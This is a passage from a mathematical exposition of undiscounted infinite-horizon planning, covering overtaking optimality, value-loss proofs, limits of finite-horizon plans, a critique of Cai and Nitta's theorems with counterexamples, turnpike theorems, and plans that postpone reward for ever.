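If the rival's capital converges to k̄, the plan's capital does too, so the bound p_T·(k_T − k′_T) tends to zero and the rival ends up no better than the plan.

If the rival's capital does not converge to k̄, the constant golden rule price p = 1/c̄ shows what happens. At this price the rival's value loss at step t is

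[ln c̄ + p·(c′_t − c̄) − ln c′_t] + p·[c̄ − (k′_(t−1)^a − k′_(t−1))].

The bracket with the logarithms is the height of the tangent above the curve, so it is zero or more. The other bracket is the amount by which sustainable consumption at the rival's capital falls short of the golden rule. It is also zero or more, and it stays above some fixed positive number whenever capital is more than a given distance from k̄. The rival is that far away at infinitely many steps, so its total loss is infinite and it falls behind the golden rule without limit. The plan stays within a fixed distance of the golden rule, so it is at least as good as every rival, which completes the proof.

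A planner that saves a quarter of its output consumes more than the best plan at first, so its total reward is higher for the first eight steps, whatever the starting capital. Its total is lower from the ninth step onward, and it eventually falls behind by about 0.026 more per step because its capital settles at 0.125. A planner that saves half its output settles at capital of about 0.354, which is too much, and eventually falls behind by about 0.085 more per step.

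The remaining alternative plan starts with one eighth of the golden rule capital and goes straight to the golden rule by consuming only 0.096 at the first step. Its shortfall is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 at that step and zero afterwards. The plan that saves a third has a smaller total shortfall, 1.04, so it is better even though it approaches the golden rule more slowly.

The optimal savings rate for a finite horizon also approaches one third of output as the horizon grows, and Cai and Nitta propose using this kind of limit to find the best infinite-horizon plan.

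### Plans that circle the golden rule

Strict concavity is a restrictive assumption. Brock wanted to cover economies with a fixed list of production activities that the planner can scale up or down. Reward is then linear over large ranges of choices, so Gale's theorem doesn't apply. Brock shows that a weakly maximal plan still exists if the golden rule is unique and his other assumptions hold.

Supporting prices explain why his economy with a growing and a consuming activity has no overtaking optimal plan. At the supporting capital price of ½, both activities have a price-adjusted reward of ½, so running either at full level causes no loss. The alternating plan can therefore switch between capital stocks of 2 and 1 forever without approaching the golden rule stock of 1½. Its only loss is 1/12, at the first step, when some labour is idle.

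Brock proves that when the golden rule is unique, the average of a good plan's choices over the first T steps tends to it. In the alternating plan, average capital tends to (2 + 1)/2 = 1½. The difference in value between two good plans' stocks therefore averages to zero, so it cannot stay above or below zero by a fixed margin. This prevents any rival from overtaking the least-loss plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the least-loss plan is at least as good as every rival.

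*Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2016) traces how economists worked out these conditions. Gale's 1967 paper implied that a best plan may not exist when there are several golden rules. Brock's example then showed that a single golden rule does not guarantee a best plan either.

Gale's cake example shows what can go wrong when the golden rule is not unique. Leaving any amount of cake uneaten is a steady state with no consumption, so every amount is a golden rule. If the first crumb has a finite marginal value and that value is used as the price, eating involves a loss, because later bites are worth less than the price. Never eating involves no loss, so it is the least-loss plan, even though it is the worst plan available. The method fails because the plans end with different stocks, and uneaten cake is still valued at the price although nobody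 will ever eat it. Brock notes that Lionel McKenzie also found an economy with linear rewards and several golden rules that has no weakly maximal plan.

### Continuous time

Engineers often model a planner that acts continuously rather than in steps. Brock and Alain Haurie extended the argument to this setting in *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (1976). The planner chooses how fast its stocks change, and integrals of reward and value loss replace the sums.

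Fabbri and colleagues apply the result when reward is concave in the stocks and their rate of change, the feasible rates of change form a closed, bounded and convex set, the golden rule is unique, and the planner can reach it from the starting stocks in finite time. Under these conditions, a plan with the least total value loss exists and is weakly maximal. Brock and Haurie also gave conditions under which an overtaking optimal plan exists, and proved that optimal plans converge to the steady state.

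If a planner can reach the golden rule in finite time and stay there, its total loss is finite, so good plans exist. In Brock's discrete model, the total loss is finite because the gap to the golden rule shrinks by a fixed share each period.

Arie Leizarowitz's *Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories for Problems with Convex Integrands* (1985) simplified the rather technical conditions for overtaking optimality. It kept essentially the assumptions that Brock and Haurie had used for weak maximality, and added that a certain linear differential equation, determined by the reward function, has only trivial periodic solutions. A nontrivial periodic solution would be the continuous version of Brock's alternating plan, circling the golden rule for ever without loss.

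Leizarowitz showed that this condition is generic, so problems that violate it are exceptional. This is reassuring for a designer whose model is only approximate, but less so for one whose model has an exact symmetry or linear structure that produces cycles. He also showed that the stocks and their rates of change need not stay within a bounded region, provided the cost function grows without limit as they grow. This suits a controller that is penalized for large deviations but faces no hard boundary.

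The problem in Brock's example doesn't arise in continuous time with a single stock. Capital in Brock's economy jumps from 2 to 1, but a stock that moves continuously must pass through the golden rule to get from one side to the other. Fabbri and colleagues report that optimal plans exist in continuous time for systems with one stock, and they give an example with two stocks in which no optimal plan exists.

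### Without diminishing returns

Many technologies have increasing returns at first, because a small operation cannot cover its fixed costs. Mukul Majumdar and Tapan Mitra studied such technologies in a one-good economy in 1982. The value-loss argument works surprisingly well for these technologies, as the proof for ln c and k^a suggests.

The value loss can be defined in the same way for any output function f(k), not only k^a, if a single level of capital k̄ > 0 maximizes f(k) − k. It still has two parts: the gap between the reward function and a tangent lying above it, and the shortfall of f(k) − k from its maximum. Neither part can be negative, whatever the shape of f, so the technology doesn't need diminishing returns, though the reward function does. If capital stays bounded and the planner can reach k̄ while consuming something at every step, a good plan exists, capital converges to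 k̄ under every good plan, and the good plan with the least loss is overtaking optimal.

However, the starting point now matters more. For example, f(k) = 3k²/(1 + k²) has increasing returns up to k ≈ 0.58. The golden rule capital is about 1.36, with consumption of about 0.59. But below k ≈ 0.38, output is less than the capital that produced it, so a planner that starts there can't build up its capital even by consuming nothing. Every plan then has an infinite loss, and the argument gives no way to choose between them. Above that threshold, the argument works as before.

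Increasing returns are more damaging when choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose the planner in Brock's economy can run one activity at full level or do nothing, but cannot mix these options. Then no steady state gives a reward above zero, while alternating between growing and consuming averages ½ per step, so the best steady state is the wrong benchmark for this planner. No supporting price exists either, because the price of capital would have to be zero for growing to do no better than a steady reward of zero, and at least 1 for consuming to do no better.

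Zaslavski (2010), in *On a Class of Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems*, proves without assuming concavity that an overtaking optimal plan exists if the largest possible reward or penalty at step t tends to zero as t grows and the planner can get from any state to any other in a fixed number of steps. Shrinking rewards amount to a form of discounting, but the total can still be infinite if they shrink slowly enough, as when the planner weights rewards by 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

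The reason is that correcting a mistake eventually loses little reward. Suppose a plan that is best over a very long horizon had earned much less total reward than some rival by an earlier, but still late, date. The planner could follow the rival until that date and then spend a few steps returning to the original plan. The return would lose very little, because rewards are tiny by then, so the combined plan would beat the original, which was assumed to be best.

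Zaslavski's plan also has a stronger property than overtaking optimality. For any margin, there is a date after which the plan's running total at every horizon T is within that margin of V_T, the best possible total for that horizon. The same date works for every starting state. He applies this result to a forest with several species of tree, where the planner may fell only mature trees and must replant the cleared land. The benefit from a harvest need not show diminishing returns.

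## Taking the limit of finite-horizon optimal plans

An existence proof shows that a best plan exists but seldom identifies it. Finite problems are easier because, for a fixed final step T, the planner can work backward from the end to find the finite-horizon optimum and its running total V_T. It can then lengthen the horizon and check how the early choices change. If the choice at every step converges as T grows, the limiting choices form the limit plan, which is conjectured to be optimal for the infinite problem.

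The conjecture holds at the fork with three corridors, where the finite-horizon optimum is corridor C at every horizon from 17 onward. It also holds in the economy with reward ln c and output k^a. There, with m steps left, the finite-horizon optimum saves the share

a(1 − a^(m−1))/(1 − a^m)

of output. With a = 1/3, that share is 0 at the last step, 0.25 at the one before, then 0.308, 0.325 and 0.331 as the end gets further away. At any given step the share tends to one third as T grows, so the limit plan is the plan that the price argument proved optimal.

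The conjecture fails for Gale's cake. Over T steps, the best plan is to eat 1/T of the cake at each step. Each slice shrinks to zero as T grows, so the limit plan is to eat nothing at every step.

The conjecture exchanges the order of maximising and letting the horizon grow. The limit plan comes from maximising at each horizon and then letting the horizon grow, whereas applying the overtaking criterion means comparing each pair of plans as the horizon grows and then looking for the best. The results can differ because each step of the limit plan is found by holding that step fixed while the final date moves away. The limit plan therefore omits anything the finite-horizon optimal plans do just before the end or spread thinly over the whole horizon. Nancy Stokey and Robert Lucas wrote in their 1989 textbook that justifying the exchange is "more challenging than one might guess" even with discounting.

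### Cai and Nitta's theorems

Cai and Nitta (2007) study a one-good economy in which output is concave in capital and utility is strictly concave in consumption. The finite problem requires the planner to finish with no capital. An infinite plan normally has some capital left at step T, so it would look worse than the finite-horizon optimum merely because that capital had not been consumed. To correct for this, Cai and Nitta let the planner consume all the remaining capital at the final step under every plan. They picture a doomsday that arrives suddenly, with just enough notice for people to eat what is left.

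Write E_T for a plan's completed total, which is its rewards up to step T − 1 plus the reward from consuming everything at step T. The theorem has two conditions. V_T must become infinite as T grows, and

(V_T − E_T(limit plan)) / V_T → 0.

The numerator is the loss from using the limit plan instead of the finite-horizon optimum, so the second condition requires this loss to be negligible relative to V_T. By the theorem, the limit plan is then optimal in a sense based on weak maximality.

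They published two extensions online in 2008. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* lets utility and technology change over time and allows discounting, but keeps the final-step rule and the condition on the ratio. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* moves to continuous time, lets the planner finish with any stock, and drops the final-step rule. Its condition divides the loss by the limit plan's own total instead of V_T, which makes no difference when the ratio tends to zero.

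The method is attractive because it requires neither a golden rule nor a prior proof that a best plan exists. Cai and Nitta object that Gale's approach starts with finding an optimal steady state, which may be impossible in most problems. They suggest checking the condition numerically when no formula for the finite-horizon optima is available.

### The reading in hyperreal numbers

The 2007 paper also interprets the limit plan. With a finite horizon T, the requirement that nothing is left after the last step means that capital must be zero at T + 1. This requirement has no obvious counterpart with an infinite horizon, because ∞ + 1 is not a different number from ∞. Requiring capital to tend to zero would be wrong, since capital tends to 0.192 under the limit plan of the ln c economy.

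Cai and Nitta therefore use hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. They represent each hyperreal by a sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, and 2, 3, 4, … represents a number exactly 1 larger. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at enough positions, meaning that the set of those positions belongs to a fixed collection called an ultrafilter.

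An infinite horizon T̃ is then a sequence of ordinary horizons. Each of these has a unique finite-horizon optimum, and together the optima form a unique best plan for T̃, with zero capital at T̃ + 1. The last operation is to round the hyperreal plan's choice at each ordinary step to the nearest ordinary number. If the finite-horizon optima settle down, this gives the limit plan. (If they do not, different infinite horizons can give different plans.)

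This gives the limit plan a meaning but does not show that it is optimal, because rounding can remove what made the hyperreal plan good. In the cake problem, the hyperreal plan finishes the cake by eating an infinitely small slice, 1/T̃, at each of T̃ steps. Rounding turns every slice into zero, so the rounded plan eats nothing. Cai and Nitta recognise that optimality among ordinary plans needs a separate proof, and they use the condition on the ratio to prove it.

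### The gap in the proof

The first steps of the proof in the 2008 discrete-time paper are sound. No rival plan's completed total can exceed V_T, because V_T is the highest total achievable over horizon T. Under the condition, V_T/E_T(limit plan) tends to 1 as T grows, so the ratio of the rival's completed total to the limit plan's has a limit inferior of at most 1.

The overtaking criterion depends on the difference between two plans' total rewards, which can grow without bound even as their ratio tends to 1. For example, if the totals over a horizon T are T + √T and T, the ratio is 1 + 1/√T and the difference is √T.

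To get from the ratio to the difference, Cai and Nitta write the rival's lead as a product:

E_T(limit plan) × (E_T(rival)/E_T(limit plan) − 1).

They conclude that the product has a lower limit of zero or less because the bracket does. This doesn't follow when the bracket tends to zero, because the factor in front of it tends to infinity and the product can then have any limit. With the totals T + √T and T, for example, the product is T × 1/√T = √T, which tends to infinity. The lemma they cite on limits of products requires the first factor to have a positive lower limit and the second to have a finite limit, and neither condition holds here. The continuous-time proof takes the same step.

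The 2007 paper defines overtaking by the ratio of totals, which avoids this step. It justifies the definition in a footnote with the same product formula, but the two definitions are not equivalent. Under the ratio definition, corridor C ties with corridor C plus a bonus of 1,000, as it does under the long-run average.

Another problem is that the condition depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale, while the overtaking criterion does not. Suppose the ln c economy starts at the golden rule, with a = 1/3. The loss tends to about 0.024 and V_T to minus infinity, so the condition holds. If the planner measures consumption as a multiple of its golden rule level, every reward rises by about 0.95 and no comparison between plans changes. But V_T now tends to 0.43 and the ratio to about 0.06, so the condition fails.

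### Two counterexamples

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and can also collect a single bonus, which is worth √n if collected at step n. If the final step is T, the agent should wait until T to collect, so the optimal total is V_T = T + √T. Under this plan, the agent is still waiting at any given step n whenever T > n. In the limit plan, the agent therefore never collects the bonus, and its total reward through step T is T.

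| Horizon T | V_T | Limit plan (never collects) | Plan that collects at step 25 | Loss relative to limit plan's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 100 | 105 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,000 | 10,005 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,005 | 0.1% |

The relative loss tends to zero, so the condition without the final-step rule holds. Yet every plan that collects overtakes the limit plan, which is the worst plan available. No plan is best, since collecting one step later always yields slightly more reward. The final-step rule would change this result, but only by counting a bonus the limit plan never collects.

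A smooth growth model can produce the same totals. Take a cake of size 1 and a reward of 1 + √c for eating an amount c. With T steps, the best plan is to eat 1/T each time, so V_T is again T + √T, and the limit plan is to eat nothing. This is a counterexample to the theorem even with the final-step rule. Eating the whole cake at step T gives the limit plan a completed total of T + 1, and the loss of √T − 1 is still negligible relative to V_T. But eating a quarter of the cake at each of the first four steps gives a total of T + 2, which is 1 more at every horizon from step 4 onward.

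Cai and Nitta called their conditions "fairly general" in the 2007 paper but later became more cautious. In the abstract of *Optimal solutions to the infinite horizon problems* (2009), the journal version of the continuous-time paper, they write that the limit "is not always optimal" and describe their conditions as special.

### A condition that works

The repair is to require the loss itself to vanish. If

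V_T − S_T(limit plan) → 0,

then no plan overtakes the limit plan. The proof takes two lines:

1. Any rival's running total is at most V_T, so its lead over the limit plan is at most V_T − S_T(limit plan).
2. That bound tends to zero, so the upper limit of the rival's lead is zero or less.

An upper limit of zero or less means that the limit plan is at least as good as the rival, so this proves that the limit plan is overtaking optimal, which is stronger than weak maximality. If the loss only comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many horizons, the same bound shows that the limit plan is weakly maximal.

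Cai and Nitta (2013) adopt this requirement for completed totals in *The "Eating up" Assumption, Transversality Conditions, and Steady States*. The argument is the same if the final-step rule applies to both plans. They now call their criterion a "modified" overtaking criterion, which is fair because consuming the remaining stock at the end of every plan can change the ranking.

The condition holds at the fork, where the loss is exactly zero from step 17 onward. It also holds in the continuous-time paper's example of finding the shortest curve from a point to a line. The straight path is best at every horizon, so the loss is always zero. Cai and Nitta show that the loss tends to zero in the ln c economy with a discount factor below 1, because it arises near the final date and discounting shrinks it.

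The two-line proof does not require the plan to be a limit, so any plan whose running total approaches V_T is overtaking optimal. Zaslavski's plan for problems with shrinking rewards has this property.

### The growth model again

Without discounting, the ln c economy fails the new condition, even though its limit plan is optimal. The loss comes from saving a third of output when the end is near and the planner should be saving less. With a = 1/3, it breaks down as follows:

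| Steps left | Best share to save | Loss from saving a third |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.331 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.0219 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 with the final-step rule, 0.405 without |

The losses depend on the number of steps left, so a longer horizon moves them to later dates without shrinking them. Their sum tends to about 0.024 if both plans consume everything at the end and about 0.43 if only the finite-horizon optimum does. Neither figure depends on the starting capital.

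V_T includes a gain from running down capital just before step T. The plan that achieves this gain is different for each horizon, so no single infinite plan can achieve it at every horizon. The vanishing-loss condition is stricter than the overtaking criterion because it compares the limit plan with a different plan at each horizon. It is therefore sufficient but not necessary for overtaking optimality, and it will fail in most economies where a planner can profit by selling off its capital at the end.

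A different theorem in Cai and Nitta's 2013 paper does not cover this case either. Its condition concerns the rate at which the completed total changes as the planner proportionally increases the stock it carries into the final step. The upper limit of that rate must be zero or more. In the undiscounted ln c economy, the rate tends to a − a/(1 − a), which is −1/6 when a = 1/3.

Under the limit plan, capital tends to a^(1/(1−a)), which is the golden-rule level. Cai and Nitta remark in their 2007 paper that this steady state differs from the one in the literature because they have taken account of the boundary condition at infinity, but that condition does not change the steady state. Their later paper shows that with a discount factor β, capital tends to (aβ)^(1/(1−a)). This level rises to the golden rule as β rises to 1.

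### Plans that are safe to begin

Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees studied a weaker property in the 1970s. They called a plan "agreeable" if following it for any fixed number of steps N, and then acting optimally for the rest of the horizon, loses a negligible amount of reward when the horizon is long. The limit plan of the ln c economy is agreeable because saving a third loses much reward only near the end of the horizon.

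An agreeable plan commits the planner only for the first N steps. Cai and Nitta treat agreeable plans as those whose total loss vanishes, which is a stronger requirement because it commits the planner right up to step T. In the example with the bonus of √n, never collecting is agreeable because an agent that waits for N steps can still collect at step T and lose nothing. An agent that will learn its final date in good time can therefore safely begin with the limit plan, but one that never learns the date may follow the plan for ever and miss the bonus. Dutta (1991), in *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan*, judges that work on agreeable plans was largely inconclusive about how they relate to optimal ones.

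### Theorems for one good

Brock proved a correct version of the conjecture for one-good economies in 1971, and Tapan Mitra generalised it in 1983. In Dutta's account of their results, zero capital produces zero output, and the planner may discard goods. Output is a continuous, concave function of capital, and utility is a continuous, increasing and strictly concave function of consumption. Both functions may change over time. Under these assumptions, each finite-horizon problem has a unique optimal plan, and these plans converge to a limit plan as the horizon grows. If an overtaking optimal plan exists, it is the limit plan. Mitra's proof requires only that a weakly maximal plan exists.

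The convergence depends on monotonicity. A plan with a longer horizon leaves some capital at step T, when a plan with the shorter horizon would consume the last of it. To leave that extra capital, the longer plan optimally holds at least as much capital as the shorter one at every earlier step. So the capital at any given step never falls as the horizon grows. Production also bounds it from above, so it must converge. Cai and Nitta find the same pattern in the ln c economy, where a longer horizon means more capital and less consumption at each step.

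These assumptions cover the general model in the 2007 paper, so that model requires no condition on ratios, only that a weakly maximal plan exists. The cake example satisfies every other assumption but has no weakly maximal plan.

With several goods, the existence of an overtaking optimal plan no longer guarantees that finite-horizon optimal plans converge to it. Dutta gives an example in which the planner chooses at the start between two goods. One supplies a unit of consumption at every step forever. The other is a growing stock that can only be consumed all at once, and at every date it exceeds the total the first good would have supplied by then. Every finite-horizon optimal plan chooses the growing stock and consumes it at the final step. The unique overtaking optimal plan chooses the steady supply, because its total eventually exceeds any amount consumed once. The finite-horizon plans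 therefore never approach it, however long the horizon. In this example, the growing stock has increasing returns and its technology changes over time. Dutta notes that Gale's 1967 paper established convergence for several goods when the technology is constant and convex.

### Turnpike theorems

Optimal finite-horizon plans often spend most of their time near the golden rule. Economists call this the turnpike property, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long trip heads for the motorway, stays on it for most of the journey, and leaves it near the destination. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) traces the image to Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, and notes that the best route may never use the motorway when the start and the destination are close together.

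The value-loss method explains the property. In the economies for which Gale proved existence, some plan stays within a fixed amount M of the golden rule's running total Tū, so V_T is at least Tū − M. The formula for running totals then limits the finite-horizon optimum's total value loss:

L_T = p·(k_0 − k_T) − (V_T − Tū) ≤ p·k_0 + M.

If each step spent more than a given distance from the golden rule loses at least δ, the finite-horizon optimal plan can spend at most (p·k_0 + M)/δ steps that far away. This bound does not depend on the horizon T.

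The limit plan's total loss has the same upper bound, so the plan is good in Gale's sense and its capital approaches the golden rule. It also has the smallest total loss of any plan. Suppose another plan lost less. For a long enough horizon, the planner could follow that plan until its stocks were close to the golden rule, then switch to the finite-horizon optimum, whose stocks would also be close to the golden rule at that date. If small adjustments are possible there, the switch would add almost no loss, so the combined plan would earn more than V_T, which is impossible because V_T is the maximum for that horizon. A least-loss plan whose stocks approach the golden rule is overtaking optimal, so the conjecture holds in these economies. The proof does not require the gap between V_T and the limit plan's total reward to shrink to zero.

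Later work relaxed the assumptions. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, derived supporting prices for weakly maximal plans in a model that changes over time, where there may be no golden rule to approach. His turnpike theorems use value loss and apply to stocks that are "reachable" in a sense he defined, but they do not require an optimal path of balanced growth. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, studied forest management, which violates the usual assumptions that the planner may do nothing and may discard goods freely. They used a condition on the benefit function that holds exactly when all good plans converge.

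Grüne, Kellett and Weller (2017), in *On the relation between turnpike properties for finite and infinite horizon*, prove that, under regularity conditions, the finite-horizon problem has the turnpike property if and only if the infinite-horizon problem does. Their result covers discounted and undiscounted problems, and one version gives rates of convergence. A planner needs such rates to choose a long enough horizon, and Dutta had noted that no general ones were available for the economic models. One regularity condition, according to *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020), is that the best achievable totals from any bounded set of starting states stay within limits that do not depend on the horizon. An undiscounted planner can meet this condition only if it measures rewards relative to their steady-state level, since otherwise the totals usually grow with T.

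The results are especially clear for linear-quadratic problems, a standard engineering model in which the state responds linearly to the controls and the cost is quadratic. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* (2018) treats the infinite-horizon problem as the limit of the finite ones and explicitly constructs its solution, which is the unique overtaking optimal one.

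## Plans that postpone reward for ever

Gale's and Brock's existence proofs compare every plan with a single best steady state. That comparison doesn't help when the planner can always gain by waiting a little longer or by spreading its reward a little thinner. In each of the three problems of this kind below, the finite-horizon optimum is easy to find, but as the horizon grows it converges to a plan that earns nothing.

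| Problem | Best plan for horizon T | V_T | Limit plan | Its total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake of size 1, with reward √c for eating c | Eat 1/T at every step | √T | Never eat | 0 |
| A button that works once and pays n + 1 at step n | Press at step T | T + 1 | Never press | 0 |
| Capital of 1 that grows 10% a step, with reward equal to consumption | Consume everything at step T | 1.1^(T−1) | Never consume | 0 |

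In all three problems, every plan is overtaken by some other plan, so no plan is overtaking optimal or even weakly maximal. The limit plan is the worst available, because any plan that ever collects a reward overtakes it.

### Why every plan has a better rival

Suppose a plan for the cake involves eating 0.16 at one step and 0.04 at another, which earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Eating 0.1 at both steps earns 0.632 and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the new plan's total reward is 0.032 higher from the later step onward. Every plan except the one of eating nothing has unequal slices, so it can be improved in the same way.

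Some plans for the cake do have an infinite total. If the slice at step t is proportional to 1/t^1.5, the running total is about 23 at step 10,000 and 76 at step 1,000,000. But V_T is 100 and 1,000 at those horizons, and the running total of every infinite plan eventually falls far below it. If a plan eats a total of r after step M, those slices earn at most √(r(T − M)) by step T, which is what equal slices would earn. Since r shrinks to zero as M grows, S_T/√T tends to zero under every plan.

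Pressing the button at step n + 1 instead of step n gives 1 more unit of reward. Randomising doesn't remove this incentive to delay, because if a plan presses at step n with probability p > 0, moving only that probability to step n + 1 raises the expected reward by p.

This can happen even when the prize is bounded. If pressing the button at step n gave a prize of n/(n + 1), pressing later would always be better, but a planner that pressed at step 99 would still be within 0.01 of any prize it could have received. With the prize of n + 1, any plan can be beaten by an arbitrarily large margin.

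In his 1968 paper, Gale used a capital stock that doubles at each step to show that an optimal plan may not exist. The planner takes what it was going to consume at some step, invests it for one more step and then consumes the proceeds. If the stock grew by 10 per cent at each step instead, postponing an amount c in this way would gain 0.1c.

A planner that accepts every such improvement ends up following the limit plan. It intends to press the button at step 5, but when step 5 comes it postpones to step 6, and so on. Each delay is correct under the overtaking criterion, but the planner never presses the button and so never gets the prize.

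Strong enough discounting can stop the delay. If everything has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, the best times to press the button are steps 98 and 99, which tie. The same risk is too small to stop a planner from waiting when its capital grows by 10 per cent a step. That planner keeps waiting unless its discount factor is below 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

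Competition can also make a player lose reward by waiting. In *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, Mitra and Sorger (2014) let several players eat from one cake, each maximising its own total without discounting. With three players and reward √c, their equations give an equilibrium in which each player eats a quarter of the remaining cake at every step. Each player's two rivals together take half the remaining cake at each step, so waiting would lower its total, and eating a quarter is its best reply.

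Each player's total is then ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. A single planner could make all three totals as large as it liked by cutting the cake into thinner slices, but no way of cutting it would be best. Competition limits the totals, which leaves all three players worse off but gives each of them a best plan.

### Growing capital under the final-step rule

The final-step rule calculates each plan's total reward up to each test date T as if the plan consumed all its remaining capital at T. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) defines a plan as optimal if no rival overtakes it when these totals are used instead of the running totals.

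With growing capital, a unit that the planner consumes at step t would have become 1.1^(T−t) units by step T. A plan that consumes c_t at step t therefore reaches step T with capital

k_T = 1.1^(T−1) − Σ c_t·1.1^(T−t),

where the sum runs over the steps before T. Adding what the plan has already consumed gives its completed total:

E_T = 1.1^(T−1) − Σ c_t·(1.1^(T−t) − 1).

The plan that never consumes has a sum of zero, so its completed total equals V_T at every test date. A plan that consumes c at step s is behind by at least c·(1.1^(T−s) − 1), which grows without limit as T increases. Under the 2008 definition, never consuming therefore overtakes every plan that consumes anything, so it is optimal.

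| Test date T | Never consume: actual total | Never consume: completed total | Consume everything at step 11: either total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 51 | 0 | 117 | 2.59 |
| 101 | 0 | 13,781 | 2.59 |

The 117 at T = 51 comes from a meal that the plan doesn't contain. At T = 101 the calculation replaces that meal with a larger one at step 101, which the plan doesn't contain either.

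The problem here is that a completed total measures what the planner could earn by stopping at T. This is reasonable if the planner will receive notice of the end in time to consume its capital, as in Cai and Nitta's picture of doomsday, but without such notice, or without an end, the planner earns nothing. The gap in Cai and Nitta's proof does not cause this problem. The limit plan's loss relative to V_T is exactly zero under the final-step rule, so the plan satisfies even the repaired condition, and the conclusion about completed totals is correct.

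Cai and Nitta also give a stricter criterion, based on the limit of the difference in totals. Under this criterion, including the final meal does not affect the comparison if the difference between the two plans' final rewards tends to zero. This holds in their discounted ln c economy, where discounting drives the final meal's reward to zero. With growing capital, however, the final meal provides the entire completed total.

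### How strong diminishing returns must be

A reward of √c, where c is consumption, gives the same limit plan as a reward of c, even though its diminishing returns give the planner a reason to spread consumption out.

Giving up a small amount of consumption at one step allows 1.1 times as much at the next. Along the finite-horizon optimum the planner can't gain from this exchange in either direction, so the marginal reward at each step must be 1.1 times the marginal reward at the next. The marginal reward of √c is 1/(2√c), which means that consumption must grow by a factor of 1.1² = 1.21 a step. Capital can grow by a factor of at most 1.1. No positive first meal can support such growth for ever, and over T steps the best first meal is

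c_1 = 0.1/(1.1^T − 1).

This is 0.063 for T = 10 and 0.0009 for T = 50, and it tends to zero as T grows. The meal at every later step also tends to zero, so in the limit the planner again never consumes.

A reward of ln c is more sharply curved, but not sharply enough to prevent endless postponement. Consumption then grows by 10 per cent a step, the same rate as untouched capital, so each of the T meals uses up 1/T of the starting capital.

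With a reward of −1/c, consumption needs to grow by a factor of only √1.1, or about 4.9 per cent, at each step. The planner can sustain this growth by consuming about 4.65 per cent of its capital at each step. The reward approaches its ceiling of zero fast enough that the total converges to about −462. No plan can achieve a larger total, so this plan is overtaking optimal. The plan is also the limit of the finite-horizon optimal plans.

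In the standard family of rewards c^(1−α)/(1−α), with ln c at α = 1, a larger α means that returns diminish faster. If capital grows at a constant positive rate, a best plan exists when α is above 1, where the reward has a ceiling, but not when α is 1 or less. Ramsey's assumption of a bliss level, which puts a ceiling on reward, therefore affects whether a best plan exists.

### Two capital goods and a unique golden rule

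Fabbri and colleagues constructed a model in which stocks are bounded, any mixture of two feasible choices is feasible, the golden rule is unique, and the planner can reach it in finite time from any positive stocks. Reward equals consumption, so it is concave but not strictly concave. Even so, no overtaking optimal plan exists when the planner starts at the golden rule or close enough to it.

The economy runs in continuous time, with two capital goods, one consumption good and one unit of labour. Each good requires one unit of labour per unit of output, together with services from both kinds of capital:

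| To produce one unit of | Capital good 1 needed | Capital good 2 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital good 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Capital good 2 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Consumption good | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Both stocks depreciate at a rate of 2/3. At the golden rule the planner holds about 0.55 of good 1 and 0.62 of good 2, and consumes 2/9 per unit of time.

If the planner starts near the golden rule and keeps all its capital and labour in use, the two stocks cycle around the golden rule for ever, completing a cycle every 3π/√7 ≈ 3.56 units of time. Consumption rises and falls but averages 2/9 over each cycle. None of these cycles has any value loss at the golden rule prices, so each is weakly maximal, as is staying at the golden rule.

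A cycle isn't overtaking optimal because a rival plan can stop investing for a short time, consume more than the cycle does, and then follow whichever cycle passes through its remaining stocks. The new cycle also averages 2/9, so the original cycle is behind by at least the rival's initial gain after every complete turn, and therefore at infinitely many times.

No other plan can be overtaking optimal, so no optimal plan exists. An optimal plan would have to be at least as good as both the original cycle and the rival. Eventually it would never be behind the cycle by more than a negligible amount, and it would be clearly ahead of the cycle during the part of every turn when the rival is ahead. Its average lead over the cycle would then stay above some positive number. But the value-loss calculation limits that lead to the difference in the value of the two plans' stocks. The average stocks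 of any good plan tend to the golden rule, so the average of that difference tends to zero, which contradicts the positive average lead.

The example settles a conjecture from 1976. Brock and Haurie had no example of a continuous-time economy with a unique golden rule and a weakly maximal plan but no overtaking optimal plan. They expected such an economy to need two stocks, although one is enough in discrete time. Leizarowitz published a two-dimensional example in 1985, but in a reduced mathematical form, not as an economy with goods and production. Fabbri and colleagues had also found a forest-management growth model without an optimal plan, but its state has infinitely many dimensions.

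This failure comes from cycling rather than postponement, and it is far less serious for the planner. If the planner stays at the golden rule, it consumes 2/9 per unit of time for ever, and no other plan can get ahead by more than a fixed amount. In the button example, a planner that always waits earns nothing.

The cycles near the golden rule are optimal when the discount rate is positive but arbitrarily small, so an optimal plan fails to exist only when the rate is exactly zero. In a growth model that Koopmans studied, by contrast, zero is the smallest discount rate at which an optimal path exists. Whether an undiscounted planner has an optimal plan can therefore depend on details that hardly affect a planner that discounts.

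### Solving again at every step

In practice, a planner can avoid fixing a final date by moving the date forward at each step. It finds the best plan for the next N steps, carries out only the first step, and then plans again for the next N steps from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. It looks well suited to an agent whose lifespan is unknown, the situation Hutter described.

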